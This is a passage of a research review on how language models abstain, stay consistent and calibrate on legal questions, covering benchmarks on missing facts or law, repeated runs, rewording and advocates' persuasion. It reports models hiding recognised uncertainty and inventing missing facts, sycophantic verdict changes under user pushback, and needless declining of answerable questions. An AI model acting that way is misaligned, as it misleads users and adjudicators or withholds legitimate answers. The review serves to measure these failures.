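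Models also make errors because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The name of the judge in a little-cited district court case is a similar fact, which fits the high error rates for such cases in the recall tests. A model can make these errors and still be well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

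Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring gives models an incentive to guess. They did not train the same model under both scoring rules, so they can't show how much a new rule would reduce guessing.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Models that reason at length before answering are usually more accurate, but they may be worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. In one example, the model is asked for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones.

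The researchers also compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to tell the user.

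The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, all well out of date, and letting OpenAI's o1 reason more had mixed effects. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning during training improved abstention instead. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to decline made models abstain more often, without many needless refusals.

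### Removing the correct holding

Each question in CaseHOLD, a standard legal benchmark, omits the explanatory note after a citation in a court opinion, and the model must choose which of five holdings belongs there. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions with a similar one from another case. Demir also added a sixth option to every question, stating that none of the listed holdings was correct.

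Demir tested six generative models, which were told to reply with the letter of one option, and four "decision models". Decision models are built from language models, but instead of writing text, they take a passage and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option, such as 55% for holding C and 30% for "none of these". TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026. It trains Jev by rewarding it for probabilities that match actual outcomes rather than for answers that people prefer.

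| Model | Type | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 73.6% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 73.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 58.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 78.4% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 60.8% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
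| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 57.0% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 62.1% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 56.5% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 50.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

When no holding was right, the generative models still picked one in 38% to 86% of the questions. Jev did so in only 30%, but it also declined to pick a holding in about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, since pplx-decider, from Perplexity, was about nine points more accurate than Jev but nearly twice as likely to pick a holding when none was right.

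Jev's low rate of wrong picks comes partly from how readily it declines. Demir measured how well each decision model separated questions with a right answer from those without one by computing the AUROC of the probability it gave to "none of these". pplx-decider separated them better, scoring 0.887 to Jev's 0.784. A firm that wanted pplx-decider to be more cautious could have it decline whenever that probability passed a lower threshold. This is not possible with a generative model that returns only a letter, because it gives no probability.

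Even with probabilities, the decision models did not outperform the best generative model. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 62.2% of the questions with no right answer and needlessly declined to answer 4.2% of the others. pplx-decider recognised 57.7% when its threshold was set to give the same rate of needless refusals. Its main advantage was price. It was as accurate as Gemini 3.8 Flash on the original CaseHOLD questions and cost about one fifty-fifth as much.

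The generative models were mostly their vendors' cheaper versions, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none. GPT-4o-mini, which did worst, is also old. The results therefore give little idea of how a vendor's strongest model would do with more time to reason. They do apply to large-scale citation checking, for which a court or firm would probably choose a cheap model.

In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was right, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Rejecting every answer with a stated confidence below 90% still cut the wrong picks to about the same level as a check by a decision model, but that threshold has to be found on questions with known answers.

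The test covers only one way for authority to be missing. It leaves out, for example, cases that a later court has overruled and cases from the wrong state. The models may also have seen the court opinions in training. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74% of the time, against 20% by chance. But replacing the case names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points, so the models did not depend much on recognising the case.

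### Requiring two models to agree

Demir also tested an agreement check, which accepts an answer only if a generative model and a decision model both choose it and sends all other questions to a person. On 3,720 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. When pplx-decider had to choose the same answer, that fell to 9.4%. But needless reviews, in which a person receives a question even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

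These percentages are shares of all questions, including those that ended without a citation. A court would also want to know what share of the citations given were wrong. On Demir's figures, that was roughly 24% for Gemini alone and roughly 15% for citations that passed the agreement check. More than a third of the questions would end without an accepted citation, because the check also stops many questions that have no right holding. Demir does not count those stops as needless reviews, but someone would still have to look for the missing authority.

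Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. Demir scores each arrangement as

*k* × wrong citations + needless reviews

If *k* is 1, both errors count the same, and Gemini alone scores 21.4 against 22.1 for the pair, where lower is better. If *k* is 5, a wrong citation counts five times as much as the other error, and Gemini alone scores 95.0 against 59.7 for the pair. If *k* is 10, the best arrangement for most pairs sends more than half of the questions to a person and lets through wrong citations on about 2% or less. Nobody has measured *k* for legal research, and Demir argues that the lawyer or firm should choose it, not the vendor.

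The remaining 9.4% consists of wrong choices that both models made. As in the Colombian benchmark, a second model can't catch an error it shares with the first. But the second model doesn't have to be expensive. GLM 5.3 Flash checked by pplx-decider gave wrong citations on 12.8% of questions, fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of the cost.

Firms that cannot send client documents to an outside service could train a small model instead. Demir tried this with Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model picked a holding on only 21.8% of questions with no right answer, a lower rate than Jev's, but it also declined 58.1% of questions that had one. Training on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions brought the two rates to 31.2% and 24.6%, close to Jev's own, and reduced the expected calibration error from 0.504 to 0.025. Training on the correct answers instead gave rates of 38.1% and 7.2%, with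 about the same calibration error. It also made the model better at separating the two kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.777. A firm that compared only the first rate would have chosen the untrained model, which was the worst of the three at telling the questions apart.

### Benefit claims that need more facts

CaseHOLD questions are about citations, but an adjudicator more often lacks a fact, especially when nobody has helped the claimant prepare the file. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) report that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. They also cite a survey of federal judges and court clerks in which missing facts were among the common faults in such parties' filings. Most legal benchmarks avoid this problem because a lawyer has already selected and ordered their facts.

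In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a test from unemployment claims, which makes it the closest of these experiments to an adjudicator's work. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave them access to the guidance it uses to train its staff. In one example, a worker quits a week after the employer cuts the hourly wage from $35 to $25. Under the guidance, the claim depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected. To judge whether the cut was unreasonable, the adjudicator needs to consider facts such as whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's.

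The researchers wrote 250 questions. In 56% of them, they left out one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the correct response was "inconclusive". The rest included all the necessary facts. Four AI systems received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through a search step. The table shows how often each system was right under a standard prompt and under a stricter one with an instruction to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about uploaded documents, has results only for the standard prompt.

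| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Inconclusive cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, stricter prompt | Inconclusive cases, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems were right on 75% to 91% of the complete cases with an eligible claimant and 90% to 96% of those with an ineligible one. They averaged 15% on the inconclusive cases. Cases missing a single fact were especially hard because they looked almost complete, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognised only 7% of them as inconclusive. GPT 5.2 recognised 70% of the cases missing four facts.

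The standard prompt probably explains part of this poor result, because it asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that a case could be inconclusive. An agency that used similar wording would get the same behaviour, but the 15% does not measure what the models can do when told they may decline.

Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 inconclusive cases (68%), although none of the files contained a disqualifying fact. A premature denial can cause hardship, and so can a premature approval, because the agency may later demand the money back.

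The stricter prompt helped every model on the inconclusive cases, but it also led GPT 5.2 to withhold decisions on complete ones. The researchers then added well-known prompting methods to GPT 5.2's stricter prompt. When told to reason step by step, GPT 5.2 got 87% of the complete cases right but only 57% of the inconclusive ones, down from 90% without that instruction. Similarly, in AbstentionBench, more reasoning led models to make more decisions, including ones they should not have made. When the researchers also told GPT 5.2 to look for gaps, it got 87% of the inconclusive cases right, but its accuracy on complete cases fell to 74%.

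### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues propose SPEC, a procedure that makes the system look for missing facts before it decides. A search step first finds the relevant law and guidance. One instance of a language model turns these into a checklist of what the decision requires. A second instance compares the checklist with the file, quoting the passage that meets each requirement and marking the items that the file does not address. A third instance reviews that work, can overrule it, and judges whether any gap could change the outcome. If such a gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts still needed.

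With Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, SPEC was right on 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the inconclusive ones. The checklist accounts for much of the gain. When one instance did all three jobs in a single pass, it was still right on 75% of the inconclusive cases, versus 44% for the same model under the stricter prompt. Removing the separate reviewer lowered accuracy on the inconclusive cases from 89% to 70%. The full procedure costs more to run than a single prompt, and its results vary with the underlying model.

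SPEC checks whether a file is complete enough to decide, without using a confidence score, whereas calibration concerns how sure a model should be given the file it has. SPEC's output is more useful to an adjudicator than a low confidence score because it identifies the fact to ask for. An agency could use SPEC to send incomplete files back for fact-finding and apply a confidence threshold to the rest.

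The benchmark has a much higher share of complete files than an agency might see. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of unemployment claims, and conclude that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice. Its advantage would grow over the standard prompts, but not over GPT 5.2 with the stricter prompt. If 87% of files were inconclusive and the error rates stayed the same, SPEC would be right on 89% of all files and GPT 5.2 on about 87%. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would be right on 87%.

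SPEC's decisions look less safe with the same mix of files. Out of 100 claims, it would correctly decide about 12 of the 13 complete ones, but it would also decide about 10 of the 87 that needed more facts, so nearly half of its decisions would be premature. This estimate is rough because an adjudicator may ask for more facts even when the file would support a decision. Still, it shows why an agency should measure the error rate among the claims a system decides as well as among all claims.

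The test files also differ from real ones because the researchers removed whole facts, whereas a real file may contain a vague statement or two conflicting accounts. An agency cannot keep asking for facts indefinitely. If nobody can establish a fact, the rules on burden of proof determine which side loses, and the experiment does not cover that stage.

### Withholding part of the law

Sometimes the facts are complete but the search has found only part of the law. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety rules. Each question depends on two linked provisions. For example, one decree classifies a floor as "windowless" if its openings are small compared with its floor area, but leaves how to measure that area to a decree on buildings. Without the second decree, a model should choose the option that the answer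 cannot be determined.

When given both provisions, the five models answered between 79% and 86% of the questions correctly. When given only the first, GPT-4o correctly declined to answer 72% of the time, and the four open models did so between 43% and 54% of the time. Accuracy with both provisions was therefore a poor predictor of how often a model would decline when one was missing. The best open model, Qwen3-32B, was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o with both provisions but declined far less often without the second. All five models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

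Some of the answers counted as failures may have been correct. Without any documents, the models got 56% to 67% of the questions right, so they could sometimes supply the missing provision from memory. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which also withholds evidence from models, does not treat such answers as clear errors. They would still be a problem for a lawyer, because the retrieved documents do not support them.

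Chae and colleagues gave two of the open models further training on legal documents. Both became more accurate when they had all the law or none of it, but they abstained less often when one provision was missing and they should have declined to answer. If a vendor reported only accuracy, the training would look like an improvement and readers would not see the drop in abstention.

Other training can have the opposite effect. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score answers and can guide the training of other models. They collected answers from four language models to 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, sometimes providing the supporting passage and sometimes leaving it out. They then trained the reward models to prefer a refusal when the passage was missing and a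 well-supported answer when it was there. The best training mix raised the reward models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers by up to 25.6 percentage points. Training mostly on Victorian law also improved results on US housing law by 16.2 points.

The training examples had to balance answer length, because refusals are usually short and a reward model can learn to give higher scores to short answers instead of justified refusals. The study measured only how reward models rank answers, not whether a legal assistant trained with one would decline to answer at the right times.

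### Declining when the answer is in the text

Models can also decline to answer when they have all the information they need. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that had explicitly overruled earlier ones. For each of 236 pairs, they asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and "true" was always correct.

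Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "true" only 100 times. When it was instead asked which case or cases the decision had overruled, it named all of them correctly in 173 of the 236 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "unknown" in most cases and was right in only 6%. GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and was right 178 times, but it wrongly answered "false" 55 times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44% of the questions (its coverage) and got about 5% of those wrong. GPT-5 answered 99% and got 24% of those wrong. A court that wanted to avoid relying on false statements might prefer Gemini, even though GPT-5 was right far more often overall. But clerks would then have to read 131 long opinions that contained the answer but for which Gemini gave none. The test can't show how well either model separates true claims from false ones, since a program that always answered "true" would get a perfect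 score.

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested for both failures with 279 questions drawn from 22 legal consultations in South Korea. Models received some statutes and had to choose whether these were enough or which other statute was needed. When the statutes were enough, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B recognised this 33% of the time, and when one was missing, it chose the right one 76% of the time. The reasoning version scored 88% and 65%. GPT-5 changed in the same direction when the researchers let it reason slightly more, from 89% and 72% to 97% and 65%. Not all the errors with incomplete law were premature decisions, because models sometimes chose the wrong additional statute.

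*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reviews earlier research on question answering and reports that large models tend to answer without enough material, while small ones decline or make mistakes even when they have enough. The legal test results do not follow this pattern closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined far too often on overruled precedents, while several of the cheaper models in Demir's test almost never declined a question that had an answer. The same model can also fail in either direction depending on its instructions, as GPT 5.2 did on the Colorado claims.

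If an agency denies a claim before anyone has asked for the missing fact, the claimant may lose benefits, while needless referrals make everyone in the queue wait longer. A stricter prompt or a higher threshold usually reduces one problem but increases the other. To reduce both, a system has to get better at telling complete files from incomplete ones, as SPEC did on the Colorado cases.

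## Experiments that ask the same legal question again

Even when a model has all the facts and law it needs, it may name one party as the winner in one run and the other in the next. Researchers measure how often this happens by repeat agreement. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article, argues that because people can measure a model's uncertainty, they can choose when to be sceptical of its answers. That works only if the model changes its answer on questions that it tends to get wrong or that divide judges.

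### Twenty runs of 500 appeals

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told o1 to make both arguments equally strong, to give no hint of the outcome, and to change the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked models which party should win.

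Three models each received every question 20 times, in identical words, with the temperature set to zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner.

| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Runs that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
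| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

They also tested o1, which reasons at length before answering, on 50 of the questions. Its answer changed on 14 of them (28%). OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, which adds randomness. All four models are now old.

The percentages in the middle column depend on the number of runs. If a model names the less likely party in 5% of its runs, 20 runs have a 64% chance of including that answer at least once, while five runs have a 23% chance. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with agreement just under 100%, so a rule that tolerated one or two differing answers would have flagged far fewer cases.

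A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. In one case about limits on commercial speech, the result depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary, and each model's answer was yes in some runs and no in others. A lawyer who read only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that another run might favour the other side.

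None of the three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested matched the courts clearly more or less often than chance. They report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of one percentage point, but they calculated that margin as if 20 runs of one question were 20 separate tests. With only 500 different questions, the margin is closer to four points.

### Why answers change at temperature zero

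With the randomness turned off, identical questions should always produce identical answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest several reasons why they do not, but cannot confirm any of them because the companies do not disclose how they run their models. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, with only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A cloud service may split the work differently when it is busy, or send the same question to servers whose chips round differently.

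These differences are tiny and usually do not matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a different word early in the analysis can lead to a different winner several paragraphs later.

At temperature zero, rounding changes the answer only when the options are nearly tied, so a model that gives one party a probability of 0.6 may still name that party in all 20 runs. Claude's low rate of instability may therefore miss some uncertainty that runs with ordinary randomness would have revealed.

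### Rewording questions about ordinary meaning

Identical prompts are a lenient test, because two lawyers would rarely word a question the same way. Researchers have studied rewording mostly with questions about ordinary meaning. American judges often interpret a word in a contract or statute as an ordinary English speaker would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the dispute was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom described in a separate opinion how he had asked chatbots about the word.

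Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had judged in an earlier study. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question ending in "no or yes", and "do you disagree" with the statement that John is covered. They read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" or to lettered options.

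Models reached the same result under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, did so on five of the 138 disputes and reached the same result under at least eight wordings on 68. Some of the wordings contain double negatives that also confuse people. But even without the four wordings that most often produced a different answer from the rest, the results were the same under the remaining five only a third of the time.

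Some models gave the same answer whatever the facts were. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, answered "covered" in all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Across the nine wordings of the question, its answers split 5 to 4 on 129 of the disputes. A model that always chose "yes" or option A would produce the same split, because those choices mean "covered" in five of the wordings and "not covered" in the other four. Repeating the plain question without rewording it would have hidden this pattern and made the model look perfectly certain.

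Apart from GPT-4, the models in this study were mostly small, and the researchers chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages. They wanted to test the claim that training on a vast amount of text is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning. *Speaking of Language* (2026) criticises that claim because learning how people use a word is different from being able to describe that usage when asked.

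Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, had earlier generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and also found that models were sensitive to wording. *Generative Gap Filling* objects that Choi reports how widely the models' answers were spread but not how often the verdict changed. A model whose probability for "covered" moves between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, is sensitive to wording but always reaches the same verdict. The objection does not apply to the insurance study, which counted changes of verdict.

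Newer models are more consistent. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, 2026), which tested GPT-5 on similar disputes with new human judgments. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 gave fairly consistent answers across wordings, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Rewording a question can show that a model responds to superficial features of the prompt, but a model that answers consistently may still read the contract differently from ordinary speakers.

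In the original study, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority human view in 83% of disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. GPT-4 was confident in some of its errors. In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the walls. The policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered", but only 17% of people thought the policy applied.

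Researchers disagree about whether this level of accuracy is good enough. Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from decided cases, and concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be wary of a tool that errs a fifth of the time and gives no well-calibrated sign of when it is wrong.

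Rewording also matters to people who write to an agency without a lawyer. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote LegalBench questions the way a calm layperson and a distressed one would put them. The effect on three leading models ranged from almost none to significant, so an agency would have to test its own model on letters like those it receives.

### How far advocates move the result

In a real dispute, each side also chooses what to argue. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of arguments affects a model acting as judge. They used 15 split appellate decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty other set-ups, some using the same models, then decided the cases from the facts and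 one argument per side.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if arguments made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as the distance from that even split:

persuadability = |wins of one advocate − wins of the other| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials against another, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average across all pairs, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairs, the stronger advocate won 63% of the time before the least affected judge and 91% before the most affected.

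Some of this is desirable, because a judge who never responds to a good argument does not give the parties a fair hearing. But how much of the effect came from better arguments is unclear. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the models consistently did. Giving an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case raised its win rate in all eight comparisons, though usually by only a few points, so legal content seems to have mattered somewhat.

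A low persuadability score can also mean that a judge is choosing almost at random. GPT-5-nano had the lowest average score at its minimum reasoning setting, but it changed its verdict 58% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Random choice would change it about 50% of the time.

The table compares such changes with repeat agreement for six of the judges. Suttle and Lillis measured repeat agreement by giving the judges only the facts and the legal question. For the last two columns, they gave each judge an argument against its earlier verdict, either in a fresh question or as a reply to its earlier answer.

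| Judge | Repeat agreement | Verdict changed when order reversed | Changed after opposing argument, fresh question | Changed after opposing argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 97% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 93% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 92% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 94% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
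| DeepSeek-reasoner | 88% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

These models are newer than those in the 500-appeal experiment, but the figures do not show whether models have become more consistent, because the two experiments measured consistency differently. If a model gave the same answer 19 times out of 20 on half of its questions and every time on the rest, its average agreement would be 97.5%, but the earlier measure would count it as unstable on 50% of questions.

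Suttle and Lillis conclude that for almost every judge, reversing the order changed more verdicts than ordinary variation between runs would. This is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verdicts changed 18% of the time after the reversal. With 97% agreement, two ordinary runs would differ at most 6% of the time. But chance alone could explain the 11% of verdicts that changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because with 92% agreement, two ordinary runs could differ up to 15% of the time.

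Repeat agreement did not reliably predict how the models handled opposing arguments. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.1 had almost the same repeat agreement, but an opposing argument in a fresh question changed Qwen's verdict 93% of the time and GPT-5.1's 17% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the steadiest judge, but when the argument came as a reply to its own answer, it changed its verdict in more than half of the trials. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An agency that ran each file 20 times would not discover any of this, because every run would present the same arguments in the same order.

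### Steady answers that are wrong

Suppose an agency runs two questions through a model 20 times each. If at least 80% of the runs agree, the agency uses the model's answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to a person. One question is whether a claimant has missed the deadline for an appeal. The statute allows 60 days, but the model gives the limit as 30 days in all 20 runs. The other is whether a worker had good cause to quit, a point on which the state's highest court once split 4 to 3. The model finds good cause in 11 runs and no good cause in nine.

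On the deadline question, agreement is 100%, so the agency issues the wrong answer, and raising the threshold would not prevent this. The agency needs a different check, such as looking up the statute. On the good-cause question, agreement is 55%, so a person decides. That is probably what the agency wants, since otherwise the worker's benefits would depend on which run the agency used. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post for settling a child custody dispute by tossing a coin.

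The model's 11 to 9 split is close to the judges' 4 to 3 split, but 20 runs are too few to show that the model has learned how judges divide. A model that sides with the worker 70% of the time would still have about a one in nine chance of doing so in 11 or fewer of 20 runs.

In the 500-appeal experiment, Claude 3.5 named the same party in all 20 runs on 447 of the questions. Its overall match rate implies that between 186 and 232 of those 447 answers (42% to 52%) went against the court, compared with 47% of answers over all its runs. An agency that accepted only Claude's unanimous answers would have changed that share by five or six points at most, and might have raised it. These were close cases, so an answer that differs from the court's is not always a legal error. The rule would have done worse at sending contested cases to a person, because judges had disagreed on all 500 and it would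 have referred only 53.

Suttle and Lillis also found settled preferences on contested questions. With arguments from different advocates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its larger thinking budget significantly favoured one party in 12 or 13 of the 15 split cases, depending on how the researchers had briefed the advocates. Such a preference is not necessarily a fault, since a human judge may also hold a firm view on a question that divides the bench. But an agency cannot infer from a steady answer that other judges would agree.

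Models' answers also seem to vary less than people's. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models and people answered 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were generally similar to people's but varied less. On a question about immigrant detention, however, the models agreed with one another but differed from people, with a model's answer higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found much less variation among models than among people on everyday inferences, even at different temperature settings. Adding randomness may therefore not be enough to reproduce human disagreement.

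*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of using language models to interpret legal texts, asks whether such methods measure what they are supposed to. Whether repeat agreement does so may depend on the kind of legal question. Curran and colleagues' results suggest that repeat agreement is a useful warning sign when the answer is a fact about the law, but the split appeals provide no similar evidence for questions of judgment.

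### No comparison with easy questions

The judges disagreed in all 500 appeals and all 15 persuasion cases. Without unanimous decisions for comparison, these experiments cannot show that models change their answers more often on hard questions than on easy ones. An agency would need to know this before using unstable answers to choose cases for referral.

Suppose 100 of an agency's 1,000 cases are contested, and the model changes its answer on 43% of them, as GPT-4o did on the split appeals. If it also changes its answer on 5% of the 900 routine cases, and the agency refers every case with a changed answer to a person, it would refer 88 cases, about half of them contested. But if the model changes its answer on 43% of the routine cases too, the agency would refer 430 cases, of which only 43 would be contested, about as many as in a random sample of 430.

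Question difficulty seems to explain little of the instability. If it were the cause, different models should change their answers on the same questions, but the correlations between the three models' repeat agreement were only 0.12 to 0.18. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11 or 12 expected by chance. This evidence is weak because every question in the set was hard. Correlations might be higher in a set that included easy questions, which all the models might answer consistently.

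The insurance disputes come closer to a fair test, because they range from cases on which people largely agreed to cases that divided them. Of the models' probabilities, GPT-4's most closely matched the share of people who answered "covered", explaining 60% of the variation between disputes. But a model could achieve much of that by separating clear cases of coverage from clear cases of no coverage. The main results do not show whether rewording changed the verdict more often when people were divided.

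A direct test could put unanimous appeals through the same 20 runs and compare them with split appeals matched by court, length and subject. The summaries would need different instructions, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to present both sides with equal strength, which would make an easy, one-sided appeal look hard.

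## Comparisons of model confidence with disagreement among judges and legal experts

The experiments with split appeals had no unanimous decisions for comparison. A few studies include both cases where experts agreed and cases where they split, and compare a model's uncertainty with a court's votes or with separate labels from several legal experts. Most use trained classifiers instead of chatbots, and their results are mixed.

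### Votes at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears many of its cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears some on request. The judgments record the vote on each article of the convention. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, extracted these votes for about 11,000 cases. Because a complaint often concerns more than one article, this gave 17,604 case-article pairs. The judges split on only about 7% of the pairs, and a single judge dissented in about 60% of the split Chamber votes.

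The researchers then trained LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020, on cases up to 2016 to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. Unlike the large language models behind chatbots, LegalBERT can't write an answer and returns only a probability of violation for each article. The researchers tested it on later cases, with 1,463 unanimous pairs and 112 split ones.

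LegalBERT did worse on the split pairs than on the unanimous ones. Its F1 score for finding violations was lower (53.7 out of 100, against 69.3), and its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher (0.299, against 0.233). On a second set of 1,000 cases that the team used for tuning, the gap in F1 was wider (42.2 on split pairs, against 71.1), but the gap in ECE disappeared (0.241, against 0.247). So there is good evidence that LegalBERT made more mistakes where judges disagreed, but little evidence that it was more overconfident there.

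Xu and colleagues also scored how hard each case was for the model. They compared LegalBERT with a second version that they had trained without any case text, which could learn only how often each outcome occurs:

score = log₂(probability of the actual outcome, with the facts) − log₂(probability of the actual outcome, without them)

A higher score means an easier case. (The paper prints the formula with the signs reversed, but its explanation matches this version.) The average was 0.77 for unanimous pairs, so reading the facts typically multiplied the probability of the actual outcome by about 1.7. For split pairs the average was −0.12, so reading the facts typically lowered that probability slightly. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

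Among the split pairs, however, the score's correlation with how evenly the judges had divided was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The score was about the same for 6–1 votes as for 4–3 votes. With 112 pairs, most of them with one dissenter, the test could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

An agency couldn't use this score to sort pending cases, because calculating it requires knowing the outcome. Before the judgment, the agency has only the model's probabilities, so it matters more whether those resemble the judges' votes.

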